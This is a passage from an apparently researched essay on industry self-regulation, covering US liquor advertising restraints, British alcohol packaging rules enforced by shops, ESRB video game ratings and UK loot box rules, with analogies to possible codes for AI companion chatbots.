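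In April 1997 Clinton asked the FCC to study how liquor commercials affected children. On 9 July the commissioners split two to two, with one seat vacant, on whether to open an inquiry. The two opponents argued that the effects of advertising on society were outside the agency's jurisdiction and that the Federal Trade Commission was already investigating. A Federal Trade Commission official, Jodie Bernstein, had said it would be hard to justify treating liquor differently from beer and wine. Kennedy's bill had meanwhile stalled. The Republican leader in the Senate, Trent Lott, called the distillers' decision a big mistake, but his party controlled Congress and showed no interest in holding hearings.

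The Supreme Court had also made such a law harder to defend. On 13 May 1996, in *44 Liquormart v. Rhode Island*, it struck down a state law that banned advertising the price of alcohol. American courts allow more regulation of advertising than of other speech, but to restrict truthful advertising of a legal product, the government must have a substantial interest and show that the restriction directly advances it, and the restriction must be a reasonable fit. Rhode Island said it wanted people to drink less, but the Court found no good evidence that hiding prices would achieve this, and pointed out that the state could raise taxes instead.

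Hemphill thought a complete ban on broadcast liquor advertising would probably fail in court. In *Prohibiting Television Advertising of Alcoholic Beverages*, an analysis for Congress, Cohen (2002) was less sure. Cohen reasoned that a broadcast ban would reduce drinking more directly than a ban on printing prices, and that courts might be more willing to allow restrictions where children were watching. Courts had already upheld a ban on indecent broadcasts between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m., so a ban on liquor advertisements during similar hours would probably be lawful. A 24-hour ban might be lawful too, but Cohen thought that far from certain.

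The ruling came after Seagram had written its memorandum and shown its first cable ad, so it can't have prompted either. It may well have reassured the rest of the industry, and Hemphill calls it a major stimulus for the November vote.

### The networks hold out

When the distillers gave up their ban, ABC, CBS and Fox immediately said they would refuse liquor commercials, and NBC recommended that its stations do the same. Several large cable channels, including ESPN and MTV, also refused them, but Black Entertainment Television accepted them.

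Robert Johnson, the owner of Black Entertainment Television, thought the networks refused spirits ads because they didn't want to annoy Hundt when the FCC was about to decide whether broadcasters should pay for their new digital channels. The agency gave them the channels free in April 1997, forgoing as much as $10 billion. If that were the whole explanation, the refusals should have ended soon afterwards, but the four big networks were still refusing a year later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Seagram to Continue TV-Radio Advertising*. They still feared losing beer advertising or provoking Congress.

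In December 2001 NBC became the first broadcast network to accept spirits advertising, Bauder reported for the Associated Press in *NBC agrees to show hard liquor ads for the first time* (2001). It made a deal with Diageo, the British company that owns Smirnoff vodka, and imposed 19 rules. Commercials could run only after 9 p.m., and actors in them had to be at least 30. For the first four months Diageo would sponsor only messages about responsible drinking. After that, one advertisement in five would have to carry such a message (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2002).

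The ordinary product commercials never ran. Thirteen members of Congress warned NBC of stricter regulation, and leaders of both parties on the House and Senate commerce committees asked it to reconsider. NBC withdrew on 20 March 2002. In PBS NewsHour's *NBC to Stop Airing Liquor Ads* (2002), a distillers' spokesman blamed the brewers' lobbying, saying that "clearly beer wants the marketplace to itself". The advertising trade had hoped that network liquor commercials would bring in $100 million, but MediaPost's *Liquor Ads On Network* reported that the figure was zero after NBC withdrew.

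The networks' restraint thus survived an open breach, which the distillers' restraint had failed to do a few years earlier. Congress threatened both groups, but only the networks had federal licences and a large income from beer to protect. Similarly, a threat of AI legislation might have more effect on an app store, which earns money from thousands of other products, than on a companion chatbot company.

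But viewers were seeing liquor commercials elsewhere. By April 1998 Seagram had advertised in 51 television markets and 119 radio markets, mostly through independent stations. By the time NBC withdrew, spirits advertisements had run on more than 2,000 radio stations and cable programmes, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Distillers then moved heavily into cable, whose channels need no broadcast licence. The Center on Alcohol Marketing and Youth, a research group critical of the industry, counted 513 spirits advertisements on national cable networks in 2001 and 33,126 in 2003. According to the group's figures in Chief Marketer's *CAMY Report Takes Aim at Alcohol Marketers*, distillers spent about $7 million on television in 2001 and more than 20 times as much in 2006.

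The networks' refusals later faded as well. VinePair, a drinks magazine, now says a viewer would think nothing of seeing a Jim Beam commercial after one for Bud Light. The networks had delayed the change on their own channels for years, but a gatekeeper protects the public only if customers have no easy way around it. By 2003, most American distillers could reach a national audience without ABC.

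### The British ban

British distillers had kept branded spirits off commercial television since it began in 1955. Liqueurs such as Drambuie and Cointreau could appear, but only as after-dinner drinks. In 1995 United Distillers, which would support Seagram the following year, planned a campaign for Bell's whisky. It sent a script to the Broadcast Advertising Clearance Centre, which checked commercials before they aired. The centre concluded that the voluntary ban was over and deleted it from its guidance from 1 June, according to Goldberg (1995) in *Ban on Advertising Spirits to Be Lifted*.

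The 40-year restraint therefore ended before anyone had broadcast the offending advertisement. Unlike the American networks, the British gatekeeper did not try to keep the ban going without the distillers. One reason may be that Britain already had binding rules on alcohol commercials. The commercials could not link drinking with sexual success or show someone drinking alone, and the actors had to look over 25. When the ban lapsed, spirits came under the rules that beer already followed, so regulators had less cause for alarm. In the United States, the distillers had to supply most of the replacement rules themselves.

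### What replaced the American ban

The distillers replaced a category ban, which forbids a practice altogether, with content rules, which permit it within limits. For chatbots, "never claim to have feelings" would be a category ban, and "claim to have feelings only to adults" would be a content rule.

DISCUS issued 26 guidelines with its November 1996 decision. They discouraged advertising to audiences that were mostly under age and ruled out cartoons and other images associated with children. The Federal Trade Commission (1999) thought this too weak because companies could still advertise where as much as half the audience was under 21, the legal drinking age. It recommended a stricter limit and outside checks on compliance. In 2003 DISCUS raised the required adult share of the audience to 70%, ordered companies to audit some of their past placements, and appointed three outside advisers.

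A board of eight senior employees of member companies hears complaints, including those about distillers that don't belong to DISCUS. If it can't reach a majority, the outside advisers decide. If an advertisement breaks the code, the board urges the company to change or withdraw it. The Distilled Spirits Council's *Semi-Annual Code Report* (2006) claims that members have complied with 100% of the board's decisions "throughout the decades". That may be true of the board's rulings on complaints, but it leaves out Seagram's breach, the most famous in the code's history.

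In the second half of 2005, the board considered seven advertisements, two from members and five from non-members. One member tightened its supervision after its celebrity guest signed autographs for people under 21 at a Canadian Club whisky event. Patrón, then a non-member, agreed to stop advertising in a sports magazine whose readership was too young. But the maker of Tommy Guns Vodka, which came in a gun-shaped bottle, stopped replying after the board ruled against it, and the maker of Ivanabitch Vodka never replied. The board could only keep urging both companies to change.

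Its members' share of American spirits sales also fell, from nearly 80% in 2005 to nearly 70% by 2010, even though Patrón had joined in between. The board received one complaint in the first half of 2010, against a non-member that promptly complied. So few complaints might mean that distillers were behaving well, or that hardly anyone knew where to complain.

The Federal Trade Commission's reviews provide stronger evidence because the agency obtained records from the companies instead of waiting for complaints. In 2008 it found that more than 92% of alcohol advertising placements met the 70% standard, according to the Distilled Spirits Council's *Semi-Annual Code Report* (2010). In its 2014 review of 14 large alcohol companies, the agency found that 93.1% of placements met the standard, according to Next TV's *FTC Report Gives Props To Alcohol Marketing Self Regulation*. Placements that missed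 the standard tended to have small audiences, so about 97% of the times someone saw or heard an advertisement, its placement met the standard. These figures include beer and wine, and they are probably weak evidence about small distillers.

The standard was easy for companies to meet. The 70% figure, which came from the 2000 census, roughly matched the proportion of adults in the population, so it excluded only programmes with unusually young audiences. A programme with ten million viewers could qualify with up to three million of them under 21. The rule also did not limit how many advertisements a company could run. According to Corporations and Health Watch's *Youth Exposure to Alcohol Ads on TV Growing Faster than Adults* (2011), young people's exposure to spirits advertising on television was 30 times greater in 2009 than in 2001.

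## British alcohol packaging rules enforced by shops

The American distillers' review board could not make a stubborn producer change its product. The British drinks industry has more power over a producer that ignores its packaging code, because it can ask shops to stop ordering the product. This can work even if the producer never signed the code, since the request goes to the shops.

### The alcopops dispute

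Leading British drinks producers set up the Portman Group in 1989 to promote sensible drinking, according to Osborne Clarke's *portman group publishes 2004 report* (2005). *Fit for purpose*, an analysis of its role, explains that the group began regulating packaging seven years later, largely because of the row over alcopops. These sweet alcoholic drinks often had names borrowed from soft drinks, and critics accused their makers of encouraging children to drink. Design Week's *Alcoholic drinks code* reported that Bass and Merrydown removed the word "lemonade" from Hooper's Hooch and Two Dogs before any code existed. The Portman Group published its code on the naming, packaging and merchandising of alcohol in April 1996.

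Not everyone thought the code was needed. Dowdy, in *New age of prohibition follows fermentation*, found little evidence that under-age drinkers were buying alcopops. The Portman Group had threatened offenders with the "full wrath of public opinion", but McKie reported in The Independent that Labour, then in opposition, immediately dismissed the code as "toothless". In July a health minister told Parliament that the government welcomed the code and would watch how well it worked (Hansard, 1996). This was a milder threat than the one in Dawson and Segerson's model, since the minister named neither a target nor a penalty.

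The code now also covers sponsorship, shop displays and branded merchandise. According to ASA's *The Portman Group*, the group covers the alcohol marketing that Britain's advertising and broadcasting regulators don't.

### From complaint to bulletin

Enforcement has four steps:

1. Anyone may complain, including a competitor, and one complaint is enough.
2. The producer gets a chance to respond, and an Independent Complaints Panel decides whether the product breaks the code. The panel can also consider rules that the complainant didn't mention.
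3. If the panel upholds the complaint, the Portman Group asks the producer to change the product or withdraw it, and offers free advice on a redesign.
4. If the producer refuses, the Portman Group issues a Retailer Alert Bulletin, which asks shops to place no more orders after a date three months away.

The bulletin is only a request, and shops can still sell their existing stock. But most major retailers have signed the code, according to Zenith Global, a consultancy that audits products for the Portman Group. British shops need a licence to sell alcohol, and under the code in force in 2013, the Portman Group could report a shop that kept stocking a banned package to its licensing authority and ask the authority to take this into account. Restaurant Online's *Laverstoke refuses to comply with ruling over 'childish' beer labels* (2013) quotes the clause.

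Enforcement by shops avoids a problem in the ten-firm example, where every firm that might punish a defector is also tempted to copy it. A supermarket isn't tempted in the same way, because it gains very little from the cartoon on one brand of beer and can stock another brand instead. It loses almost nothing by dropping the beer, but the producer may lose most of its customers.

### Producers who resisted

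In 2025 Zenith Global complained about Liquor Zaar's O.J Premium Strong Beer. The beer was 8.5% alcohol, and its can showed a cartoon man flexing his muscles and repeated the word "strong" several times, The Grocer reported. The can held 4.4 units of alcohol and could not be resealed. The panel found that the design put too much emphasis on strength, and that the can indirectly encouraged people to drink too much because it had no suggestion to share it and no information about servings. But the panel rejected the argument that the muscular figure implied the beer would make drinkers stronger.

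Liquor Zaar never replied, despite several invitations. In September the Portman Group asked shops to stop ordering the beer after 15 December 2025 (*Retail Alert Bulletin issued against O.J Premium Strong Beer*). The bulletin was the first of its kind since 2023.

In the next dispute, the panel ruled that Bubble Yum, a drink made by Sip N Drip, appealed particularly to under-18s and did not make it clear enough that it was alcoholic. Its label had brightly coloured lips and a dripping bubble font. Sip N Drip did negotiate and showed the panel a new label, but they could not agree on the changes, so the Portman Group asked shops to stop ordering the drink after 14 April 2026 (Convenience Store (2026)).

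The effect of either bulletin is hard to judge because the Portman Group's announcements about the O.J can and about its 2025 audit give no figures for how many shops complied. Supermarkets probably complied, if they stocked these products at all. A strong beer from a little-known producer may depend more on independent corner shops, which have less reason to worry about relations with a trade body.

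Some producers resist because they think the panel is wrong. In 2020 it ruled that cartoon animals on a can of lager from Lost and Grounded, a small brewery, made the can particularly appealing to children. The brewery replied that it sold the lager at a premium price, in the beer section, in a can clearly marked "India Pale Lager". It told The Drinks Business that changing a design central to its brand because of a single complaint was "simply not practical". The Portman Group asked shops not to order the lager in its existing packaging after 3 June 2020, according to Morning Advertiser's *Brewery opposes branding ruling* (2020).

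Lost and Grounded agreed that brewers shouldn't market to children but disputed that it had done so. An AI company could make the same defence if a panel decided that its chatbot's "I'm glad that helped" was a claim to have feelings. The bulletin applies equally to a company that accepts the rule but disputes the ruling and to one that never answers letters. This makes enforcement simpler, but a small producer with a reasonable objection has to pay for a redesign or risk losing the shops that stock its products.

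### Large companies judging small ones

Good Beer Hunting's *Are the UK's Largest Drinks Corporations Regulating the Brands of Their Smaller* (2017) describes the case of Tiny Rebel, a Welsh brewery that sold its Cwtch ale in a brightly coloured can. In July 2017, an anonymous complainant said the can was aimed at the wrong age group, but conceded that on a closer look it obviously contained beer. The panel upheld the complaint anyway, and the Portman Group issued a bulletin. The magazine called the group's mission "outdated at best and anti-competitive at worst".

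The suspicion is reasonable. The eight companies that once funded the group accounted for more than half of the British alcohol market, and all of them competed with small brewers. The group now has 21 funders, including Diageo, Heineken and Budweiser's British business. A large company can spread the cost of a redesign over millions of cans, while a small brewery that relies on unusual artwork to sell its beer has more to lose from a rule against cartoons.

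However, the panel does rule against its funders' brands. On 16 October 2026 it upheld a complaint against four cartons of BeatBox, a fruit-flavoured alcoholic drink (Portman Group, *Complaint upheld against BeatBox Products*, 2026). BeatBox belongs to AB InBev (Holland, *AB InBev's BeatBox rapped in UK over packaging*, 2026), which is also the parent of Budweiser's British business. One ruling can't show that the panel treats everyone equally, but it is some evidence that the panel doesn't exist only to hold back its funders' rivals.

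The BeatBox ruling also shows how the panel applies a vague standard. The complainant had objected to the "juice-box format". The panel decided that a carton alone would not have broken the rule, but that the combination of chunky bubble writing, thick black outlines, bright colours, sweet flavours and simple cartoons did. People could easily disagree about how to weigh these features, but the code can work without agreement because one panel has the final say and its published decisions show producers where it draws the line. An AI code that banned systems from claiming to have feelings could work the same way, provided companies accepted somebody's right to decide.

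### Complaints and compliance

The Portman Group received 96 complaints in 2025, of which 47% came from members of the public, 38% from Zenith Global, and 15% from competitors and interest groups. The panel upheld half of the cases it considered. According to The Spirits Business' *Nearly half of alcohol complaints about under-18 appeal* (2023), there were 60 complaints in 2022, when the panel upheld five cases and rejected 16, and 42 in 2023, when it upheld 13 and rejected four. Without Zenith Global's complaints, the 2025 total would have been about 60, so the apparent rise since 2022 came from the auditor rather than from growing public dissatisfaction.

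Zenith Global checked a random sample of 500 products, weighted by each type of drink's share of the market. Of these, 471 (94%) complied with the code. Harpers' *Portman Group finds 'near universal' adherence to alcohol advertising standards* (2026) reports that another three fell outside the Portman Group's remit, which leaves 26 in breach. Both recent bulletins arose from this audit, so the producers of the other 24 or so products agreed to change or withdraw them without a bulletin.

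Producers that changed their labels may have feared a bulletin, or they may have found doing so cheaper than arguing. The Portman Group also gave 377 pieces of advice in 2025, some of which presumably stopped bad designs before they reached shops, an effect that counts of rulings can't measure.

The O.J can reached the panel because an auditor picked it out. A system that waited for complaints, as the American distillers' board did, might have missed it. The Portman Group now plans an audit every two years.

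Still, 94% is the industry's own figure, measured against its own code. Outside auditors chose the products and assessed them first, but the Portman Group's panel made the final decisions. Any breach the auditors missed would have counted as compliance.

### What independent researchers found

Researchers outside the industry have reported much worse results for alcohol marketing online. *Effectiveness of Regulatory Policies on Online/Digital/Internet-Mediated Alcohol Marketing*, a systematic review, identified five studies that compared brands' online content with the industry's own codes. Three examined Facebook pages, one examined Twitter and one examined the brands' websites. The studies found posts that promoted heavy drinking or linked alcohol with social and sexual success. In Noel and Babor's Facebook study, 82% of the advertisements broke at least one guideline, although the review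 notes that the sample was limited.

An 82% violation rate and a 94% compliance rate can both be accurate, because the five studies examined online marketing and the audit examined packages. A brand can publish a new post every day, and few posts stay in view long enough for a complaint to matter. A package keeps the same design for months or years and reaches customers through shops that can refuse to stock it. The rates may also differ because academics applied the codes in the online studies, while the industry's panel applied its own in the audit. Academics may read a rule against "social success" more strictly than the people who wrote it intended. To tell how much of the gap comes from the type of marketing and how much from the judges, researchers would have to judge the same 500 packages without seeing the panel's decisions.

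Like the British code, Australia's has a complaints panel and a service that checks advertisements before publication, but companies face no legal or financial penalty for breaking it, according to *Analysis of Alcohol Industry Submissions against Marketing Regulation*. Industry representatives held three of the six seats on its management committee. In *What should be done about policy on alcohol pricing and promotions*, researchers interviewed Australian alcohol policy experts, who agreed unanimously that the system wasn't working. One called it a "sham". Another complained that two government inquiries had reached the same conclusion and that governments of different parties had kept the code anyway. These interviews record informed opinion and can't establish how often companies broke the rules. But if the second expert was right about the inquiries, Australian drinks companies had good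 reason to doubt that a law would follow if their code failed.

*Harmful Marketing*, a public health article, claims that American alcohol codes have no independent oversight, monitoring or enforcement, and that companies often disregard them. The first claim is overstated, because the Federal Trade Commission has reviewed companies' records. But those reviews measured who was likely to see an advertisement, and an advertisement shown to a suitable audience can still break the rules on content.

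The Portman Group defends its system mainly by saying that producers have changed or withdrawn more than 170 products because of the code, and that the industry has updated the code five times without using Parliament's time or public money. Its chief executive, Matt Lambert, said the audit "demonstrates the strength of the self-regulatory model". The audit suggests that most packages follow the code, but it can't show whether the code is strict enough or whether children drink less because of it. When the Portman Group first revised the code, The Independent reported that under-age drinking had doubled in a decade that began before the code existed.

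### The limits of a shop's refusal

A shop can block a can of beer because the can is a physical object that looks the same to every customer, so the panel needs to examine only one. A chatbot is more like a brand's Facebook page because its content can keep changing. It writes a new reply each time, and its character may change after an update or when a user gives it different instructions. A three-month deadline is workable for beer, but a banned phrase in a companion chatbot could be replaced several times in that period.

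Even producers of physical goods can bypass shops. In 2013 Laverstoke Park Farm refused to change the labels on its organic ale after the panel ruled against them, and went on selling the beer from its own website at £19.99 for 12 bottles. Few people buy beer that way, so a brewer still loses sales when shops refuse to stock its beer. A chatbot company refused by app stores can still reach most of its customers through its own website, although it may lose those who look only in app stores.

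A bulletin also applies to only one product, so the producer is free to launch another. In 2023 the panel ruled against Cosa Nostra Scotch Whisky, whose packaging it thought glamorised the Mafia and guns. The producer refused to comply, so the Portman Group issued a bulletin. Asian Trader reports that the group had already issued one against the same producer in 2014, over Red Army Vodka. The first bulletin would have been a much stronger deterrent if shops had refused everything the company made.

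The Portman Group has less power when companies reach the public without going through shops. According to Osborne Clarke, its separate code on sponsorship relies on bad publicity and the possibility of expelling persistent offenders from the group. The threat of expulsion has no effect on companies that never joined.

The packaging code is also easier to obey than a ban, because it regulates how a drink is presented and leaves the drink on sale. Liquor Zaar could have kept its 8.5% beer and printed the strength in smaller type. BeatBox can keep its fruit flavours if its cartons look less childish and make the alcohol obvious. The nearest AI equivalent would be a rule that every chatbot must make clear it is a machine. A companion company could follow that rule and still sell companionship. A rule against chatbots saying they feel love or loneliness would cost the company far more than redesigning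 a can costs a brewer.

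## Video game age ratings

Nearly every video game in American shops carries an age rating from the Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB), which game publishers set up in 1994. No law requires the ratings, but they have survived a scandal over one of the country's best-selling games and a Supreme Court ruling that removed much of the legal threat behind them.

### How rival companies agreed on one board

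In 1993 Sega and Nintendo, the leading console makers in the United States, both offered *Mortal Kombat*, a fighting game in which the winner could tear out the loser's heart. Nintendo insisted on a version without blood. Sega put its own age rating on the box and let players restore the blood with a code, and its version sold better. Like an adherent in the ten-firm example with rivalry, Nintendo lost customers to a competitor because of its restraint.

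Senators Joseph Lieberman and Herb Kohl led hearings on violent games in December 1993 and March 1994, where Sega and Nintendo attacked each other's conduct. Between the hearings, Lieberman introduced a bill to create a federal commission that could impose ratings if the industry's own system proved inadequate. The bill was close to the threat in Dawson and Segerson's model, since companies could avoid the law by doing roughly what it would have required.

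Sega offered its own rating council as the common standard. According to Game Developer, a trade site, other companies refused because they did not want to appear allied with a major competitor. Publishers instead formed a trade body and a neutral board, which they presented to Congress in 1994, and the bill went no further. Rivals might raise the same objection to an AI code written by Microsoft, even a sensible one.

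Nintendo allowed blood in *Mortal Kombat II* that year. The content rule the industry had agreed on demanded less of publishers than Nintendo's own ban on gore, which probably made the rule easier to keep.

### From the contract to the shop shelf

The system has four stages, as Vance (2006), in *Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance Before the U.S. Senate Committee*, and ESRB's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe:

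1. The publisher completes a questionnaire and sends the board a video that includes the game's most extreme content. At least three trained raters with no ties to the industry recommend a rating. The strictest ratings are M (Mature, for ages 17 and over) and AO (Adults Only, for ages 18 and over).
2. A contract obliges the publisher to disclose all relevant content and follow an advertising code. If the publisher hides something, the board can fine it up to $1 million, demand new labels or a recall, or stop rating its games.
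3. Console makers refuse games that have no rating. They also refuse AO games.
4. Most shops refuse unrated games, and most large chains refuse AO games as well.

The last two stages make the contract effective. In 2006, 17 retail chains accounted for 90% of American game sales, so a few companies could keep a game out of most of the market. The Escapist, a games magazine, called the refusal of a rating a "virtual kiss of death". A publisher that left the rating system would lose most of its customers and gain only the freedom to sell games without a label.

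The same refusals make the AO rating almost a ban. The board has given it to only about 25 released games, and publishers usually cut a game to avoid it, as Rockstar Games did with *Manhunt 2* in 2007. Because the industry funds the board, some consumer groups suspected that raters also felt this pressure and gave an M to games that deserved an AO. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported this criticism and the board's reply that publishers remove the offending scenes themselves. The criticism and the reply could both be true. The raters also depend on the publisher's honesty, because they generally watch no more than 45 minutes of footage from a game that may take 50 hours or more to finish.

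### The hidden scene in San Andreas

Rockstar's *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* was the best-selling game in the United States in 2004, according to The Washington Times (2006). The board had rated it M. In summer 2005, a hacker released a program, "Hot Coffee", that unlocked a sexually explicit mini-game in the PC version. Rockstar had disabled the mini-game but left it in the code without telling the board. Console owners later found ways to reach it too.

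The board investigated for about a month, then changed the rating to AO. It made Rockstar tell shops to stop selling the game until they could put AO stickers on their copies or exchange them for a version without the scene. Many national chains pulled the game from their shelves. The FTC reported that the game's publisher, Take-Two, put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million.

The minimum ages for the M and AO ratings differ by only one year, but large shops sold M games and refused AO games. The change from M to AO therefore cost Take-Two over $24 million, compared with the $1 million maximum fine that the board later adopted. From July 2005, publishers also had to disclose any relevant content left in a game's code, even if players weren't supposed to reach it.

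The FTC charged Take-Two and Rockstar with deceiving consumers and settled with them in June 2006. The settlement imposed no fine, but it required both companies to disclose content relevant to a rating and exposed them to penalties of up to $11,000 for each later violation. Members of Congress complained that the agency had taken nearly a year to do so little. By then, the shops had already cost the companies much more than the settlement did.

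Rockstar never openly rejected the ratings, so the case is better evidence about how breaches are policed than about whether companies will stay in an agreement. The board could punish a market leader, but only after outsiders had found the breach. Vance, who ran the board, argued that no rating system could have found the scene before release. She was defending her own organisation, but she was probably right about any system in which publishers choose the footage that raters see.

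A chatbot maker could face a similar dispute if users found instructions that made its product claim to suffer. The board settled the issue by holding publishers responsible for everything they left in the code. That rule would be much harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can list everything it might say.

### Undercover shoppers

From 2000 to 2012, the FTC repeatedly sent unaccompanied 13- to 16-year-olds to try to buy M-rated games, along with films and music that carried warnings. The table shows the share who managed to buy each product, combining results from FTC (2009), a report to Congress, with those of the two later surveys. Under-17s need an adult with them to see an R-rated film at the cinema. The FTC did not test DVDs before 2003.

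| Survey | M-rated games | R-rated film tickets | R-rated DVDs | Explicit music CDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 85% | 46% | – | 85% |
| 2001 | 78% | 48% | – | 90% |
| 2003 | 69% | 36% | 81% | 83% |
| 2005–06 | 42% | 39% | 71% | 76% |
| 2008 | 20% | 35% | 47% | 56% |
| 2009 | 20% | 28% | 54% | 72% |
| 2010–11 | 13% | 33% | 38% | 64% |
| 2012 | 13% | 24% | 30% | 47% |

For games, the teenagers visited 406 shops in 2005–06 and 253 in 2008, according to the FTC and Game Developer's *FTC Survey Shows Kids Unable To Buy Mature Games*. They made 250 attempts to buy games in 2009, and the FTC's figures for each chain add up to 278 in 2010–11. With 250 attempts, a result of 20% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the fall from 85% to 13% is too large to be due to chance.

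A change of method explains part of the decline. Before 2008, the FTC sent teenagers to the nearest shop, whatever its size. From 2008, it assigned them to large chains according to market share. In 2005–06, national chains had sold M-rated games to 35% of the teenagers, and local and regional shops to 63%. The 2008 result should therefore be compared with 35%, not the overall rate of 42%. The later surveys also don't show how often small shops sold these games to teenagers.

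Even so, the chains improved much more on games than on other products. The FTC found that in 2012 Target refused all 37 teenagers who tried to buy an M-rated game but sold R-rated DVDs to 51% of those who tried to buy them. A general improvement in age checks would have affected sales of both. Game retailers had promised in late 2003 to require buyers of M-rated games to be at least 17. In November 2005 the ESRB formed a council of large retailers, which agreed to help pay for undercover checks of their own shops. By 2009, seven of the eight major game retailers had tills that prompted cashiers to ask for identification.

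Lawmakers were pressuring these shops at the time. In late 2005 Senator Hillary Clinton introduced a bill to fine shops that sold M-rated games to minors, and California passed its own law. The surveys can't separate the effect of this pressure from the effect of the retailers' promise, which may itself have been a response to the pressure.

A refusal at the till doesn't keep a game from a child whose parents will buy it. An FTC study that Vance cited found that adults took part in 83% of game purchases. In 2005 the National Institute on Media and the Family, a campaign group, surveyed more than 600 schoolchildren, and seven in ten said they played M-rated games. Most of the improvement in shops' enforcement came later, but parents could have bought many of those games anyway. The ratings may have done more by informing parents than by stopping sales to children. The FTC found that among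 parents whose children played games, the share who used the ratings most or all of the time rose from 22% in 2000 to 61% in 2006.

### The Supreme Court removes the threat

California's 2005 law banned the sale or rental of violent games to minors and required a large "18" on the box (Corn-Revere, 2011, *Supreme Court Affirms Invalidation of California Restrictions on Violent Video Games*). Lower courts blocked the law, and the Supreme Court struck it down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* on 27 June 2011.

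Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five of the seven, gave games the same protection as books. California therefore had to meet a stricter test than Rhode Island had faced over its alcohol advertising law. It needed a compelling reason for the restriction and could limit no more speech than necessary. Scalia found that California had not shown violent games harmed children. He also thought the law too broad, in part because a voluntary rating system already informed parents, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*. The Court cited the FTC's finding that shops refused 80% of under-age buyers.

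The industry's restraint helped to defeat the law that threatened it. Retailers had a strong reason to enforce the ratings while the case was pending, because the Entertainment Merchants Association's *Brown v. EMA (formerly VSDA v. Schwarzenegger)* lists voluntary enforcement among the arguments against the law.

### Why the ratings held

Shops were no more willing to sell M-rated games to teenagers a year after the ruling, which suggests that fear of legislation was not their only reason for enforcing the ratings. In the spring of 2012, teenagers could buy these games in only 13% of attempts, the same as before. A year may be too short for habits to change, and the survey is now old, though the ESRB still quotes its 87% refusal rate, so it is weak evidence about shops today. But console makers and most major retailers still require ratings, and publishers have not collectively rejected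 the system.

The most likely reason is that shops and console makers had made leaving the rating system unprofitable. A shop that refuses an unrated game loses one product but keeps a label that parents recognise. As long as most shops and all console makers refuse unrated games, a publisher gains nothing by leaving, whatever Congress does. The American distillers had no such protection after 1996, because independent stations and cable channels were willing to sell them airtime.

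Ratings also cost publishers fairly little. In 2008, M-rated games made up 16% of games sold and included four of the ten best-selling console titles. A publisher could still make a lot of money from violent games if it labelled them correctly, while a distiller that followed the old ban could not advertise on television at all.

Some legal risk remained too. The FTC could still treat a misleading rating as deception, as it had with *San Andreas*. Justice Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts, who cast two of the seven votes against California's law, objected to its vagueness and left room for a better-drafted one. Still, the risk was much smaller than in 1994. The threat of a law probably mattered more in creating the system than in keeping it going.

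### Where online sales weakened control

In 2009 the FTC tested six retailers' websites and found that all of them let a customer buy an M-rated game with a gift card, which anyone could buy with cash. The rating system had a bigger gap on phones. Apple's App Store offered over 100,000 apps that November, and games were the most popular category, but the ESRB's website listed only 75 rated mobile games. The ESRB could manage three raters per game when it was issuing about 1,100 ratings a year, but app stores had far too many games for that.

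The board and its foreign counterparts now use a questionnaire to rate games sold only online. ESRB's *Ratings Process* explains that the developer answers questions about the content and immediately receives a rating, which the board can correct later. The Google Play, Nintendo, PlayStation and Microsoft stores use this system, while Apple assigns its own age ratings.

The board considers quick correction an effective form of enforcement because a store can change an online label immediately, while a printed box is hard to change. Correction protects later customers but is a weak deterrent, since a developer that understates its content may face no consequence beyond a corrected label. The board's fines apply to publishers of boxed games, and it only "strongly" encourages online publishers to follow its advertising rules.

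PC publishers can avoid the ratings altogether, because Steam, the dominant online shop for PC games, does not require them. In 2015 Steam sold *Hatred*, which the ESRB had rated AO purely for violence. In 2018 Steam's owner, Valve, adopted a policy of trying to carry any game that was legal to distribute. An AO rating no longer shuts a PC developer out of most of its market, although the console makers still refuse AO games.

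### Pressure from payment companies

In July 2025 the campaign group Collective Shout wrote an open letter to the heads of PayPal, Mastercard, Visa and other payment companies, accusing them of profiting from games about rape, incest and child sexual abuse, according to Bounding Into Comics' *Valve Fires Back After Mastercard Denies Role In Steam Adult Content Purge*. That month Valve removed some sex games from Steam and banned "certain kinds of adult content" that broke payment companies' standards, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. Itch.io, a shop popular with small developers, then hid its adult games from search.

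Mastercard denied that it had required the restrictions. Valve replied that Mastercard's demands had reached it through payment processors, the firms that handle card payments for shops. Valve said it had told the processors that it carried legal games, but they rejected this, citing a Mastercard rule and the risk to Mastercard's brand, according to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025). Both accounts can be true if the processors applied Mastercard's general rule and Mastercard gave no order about any particular game.

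Payment companies closed some of the gap that Steam had opened, but without the rating board's procedures. A publisher that dislikes an ESRB rating can revise the game or appeal, and it knows what each rating means. Developers on Itch.io had much less guidance. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* quotes a teacher of game design who says that Itch.io hid every game flagged as sensitive, including games that dealt with difficult subjects but had no sexual content. A small store that depends on card payments has good reason to remove more games than it needs to.

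Payment companies' power is also limited to products that people pay for. Itch.io soon began to restore free adult games to its search results. A companion chatbot that charges a monthly subscription would face the same pressure, but one funded by advertising might not.

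## Loot box disclosure rules

Age ratings lasted because shops and console makers refused games without them. Britain's rules on loot boxes, the paid random rewards in many games, were not backed by a similar refusal. Xiao and Lund found in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (2025) that most of the highest-earning iPhone games broke the rules, even though the rules stayed formally in force.

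### Why companies sell random rewards

A player who buys a loot box doesn't know what is inside. The box might be a pack of footballers in a football game or a set of weapons in a fantasy game. Players often pay with in-game currency that they bought with real money.

Loot boxes are profitable because each one is cheap and the best rewards are rare, so players keep buying. *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023) cites the game *Art of Conquest*, where some rewards had a 1 in 125,000 chance of appearing in a £2.50 box. If the odds never changed, a player would spend £312,500 on average to win one. In mid-2021, 77 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games in Britain contained loot boxes. Apple rated 30 of the 100 games suitable for four-year-olds, and 17 of those 30 contained loot boxes.

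Critics compare loot boxes to gambling and worry that children and problem gamblers will overspend. Surveys have linked loot boxes to problem gambling, but whether loot boxes cause it is less clear. Academics advising PEGI, the European counterpart of the ESRB, noted that there was no hard evidence of harm, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026).

### Britain asks the industry to act first

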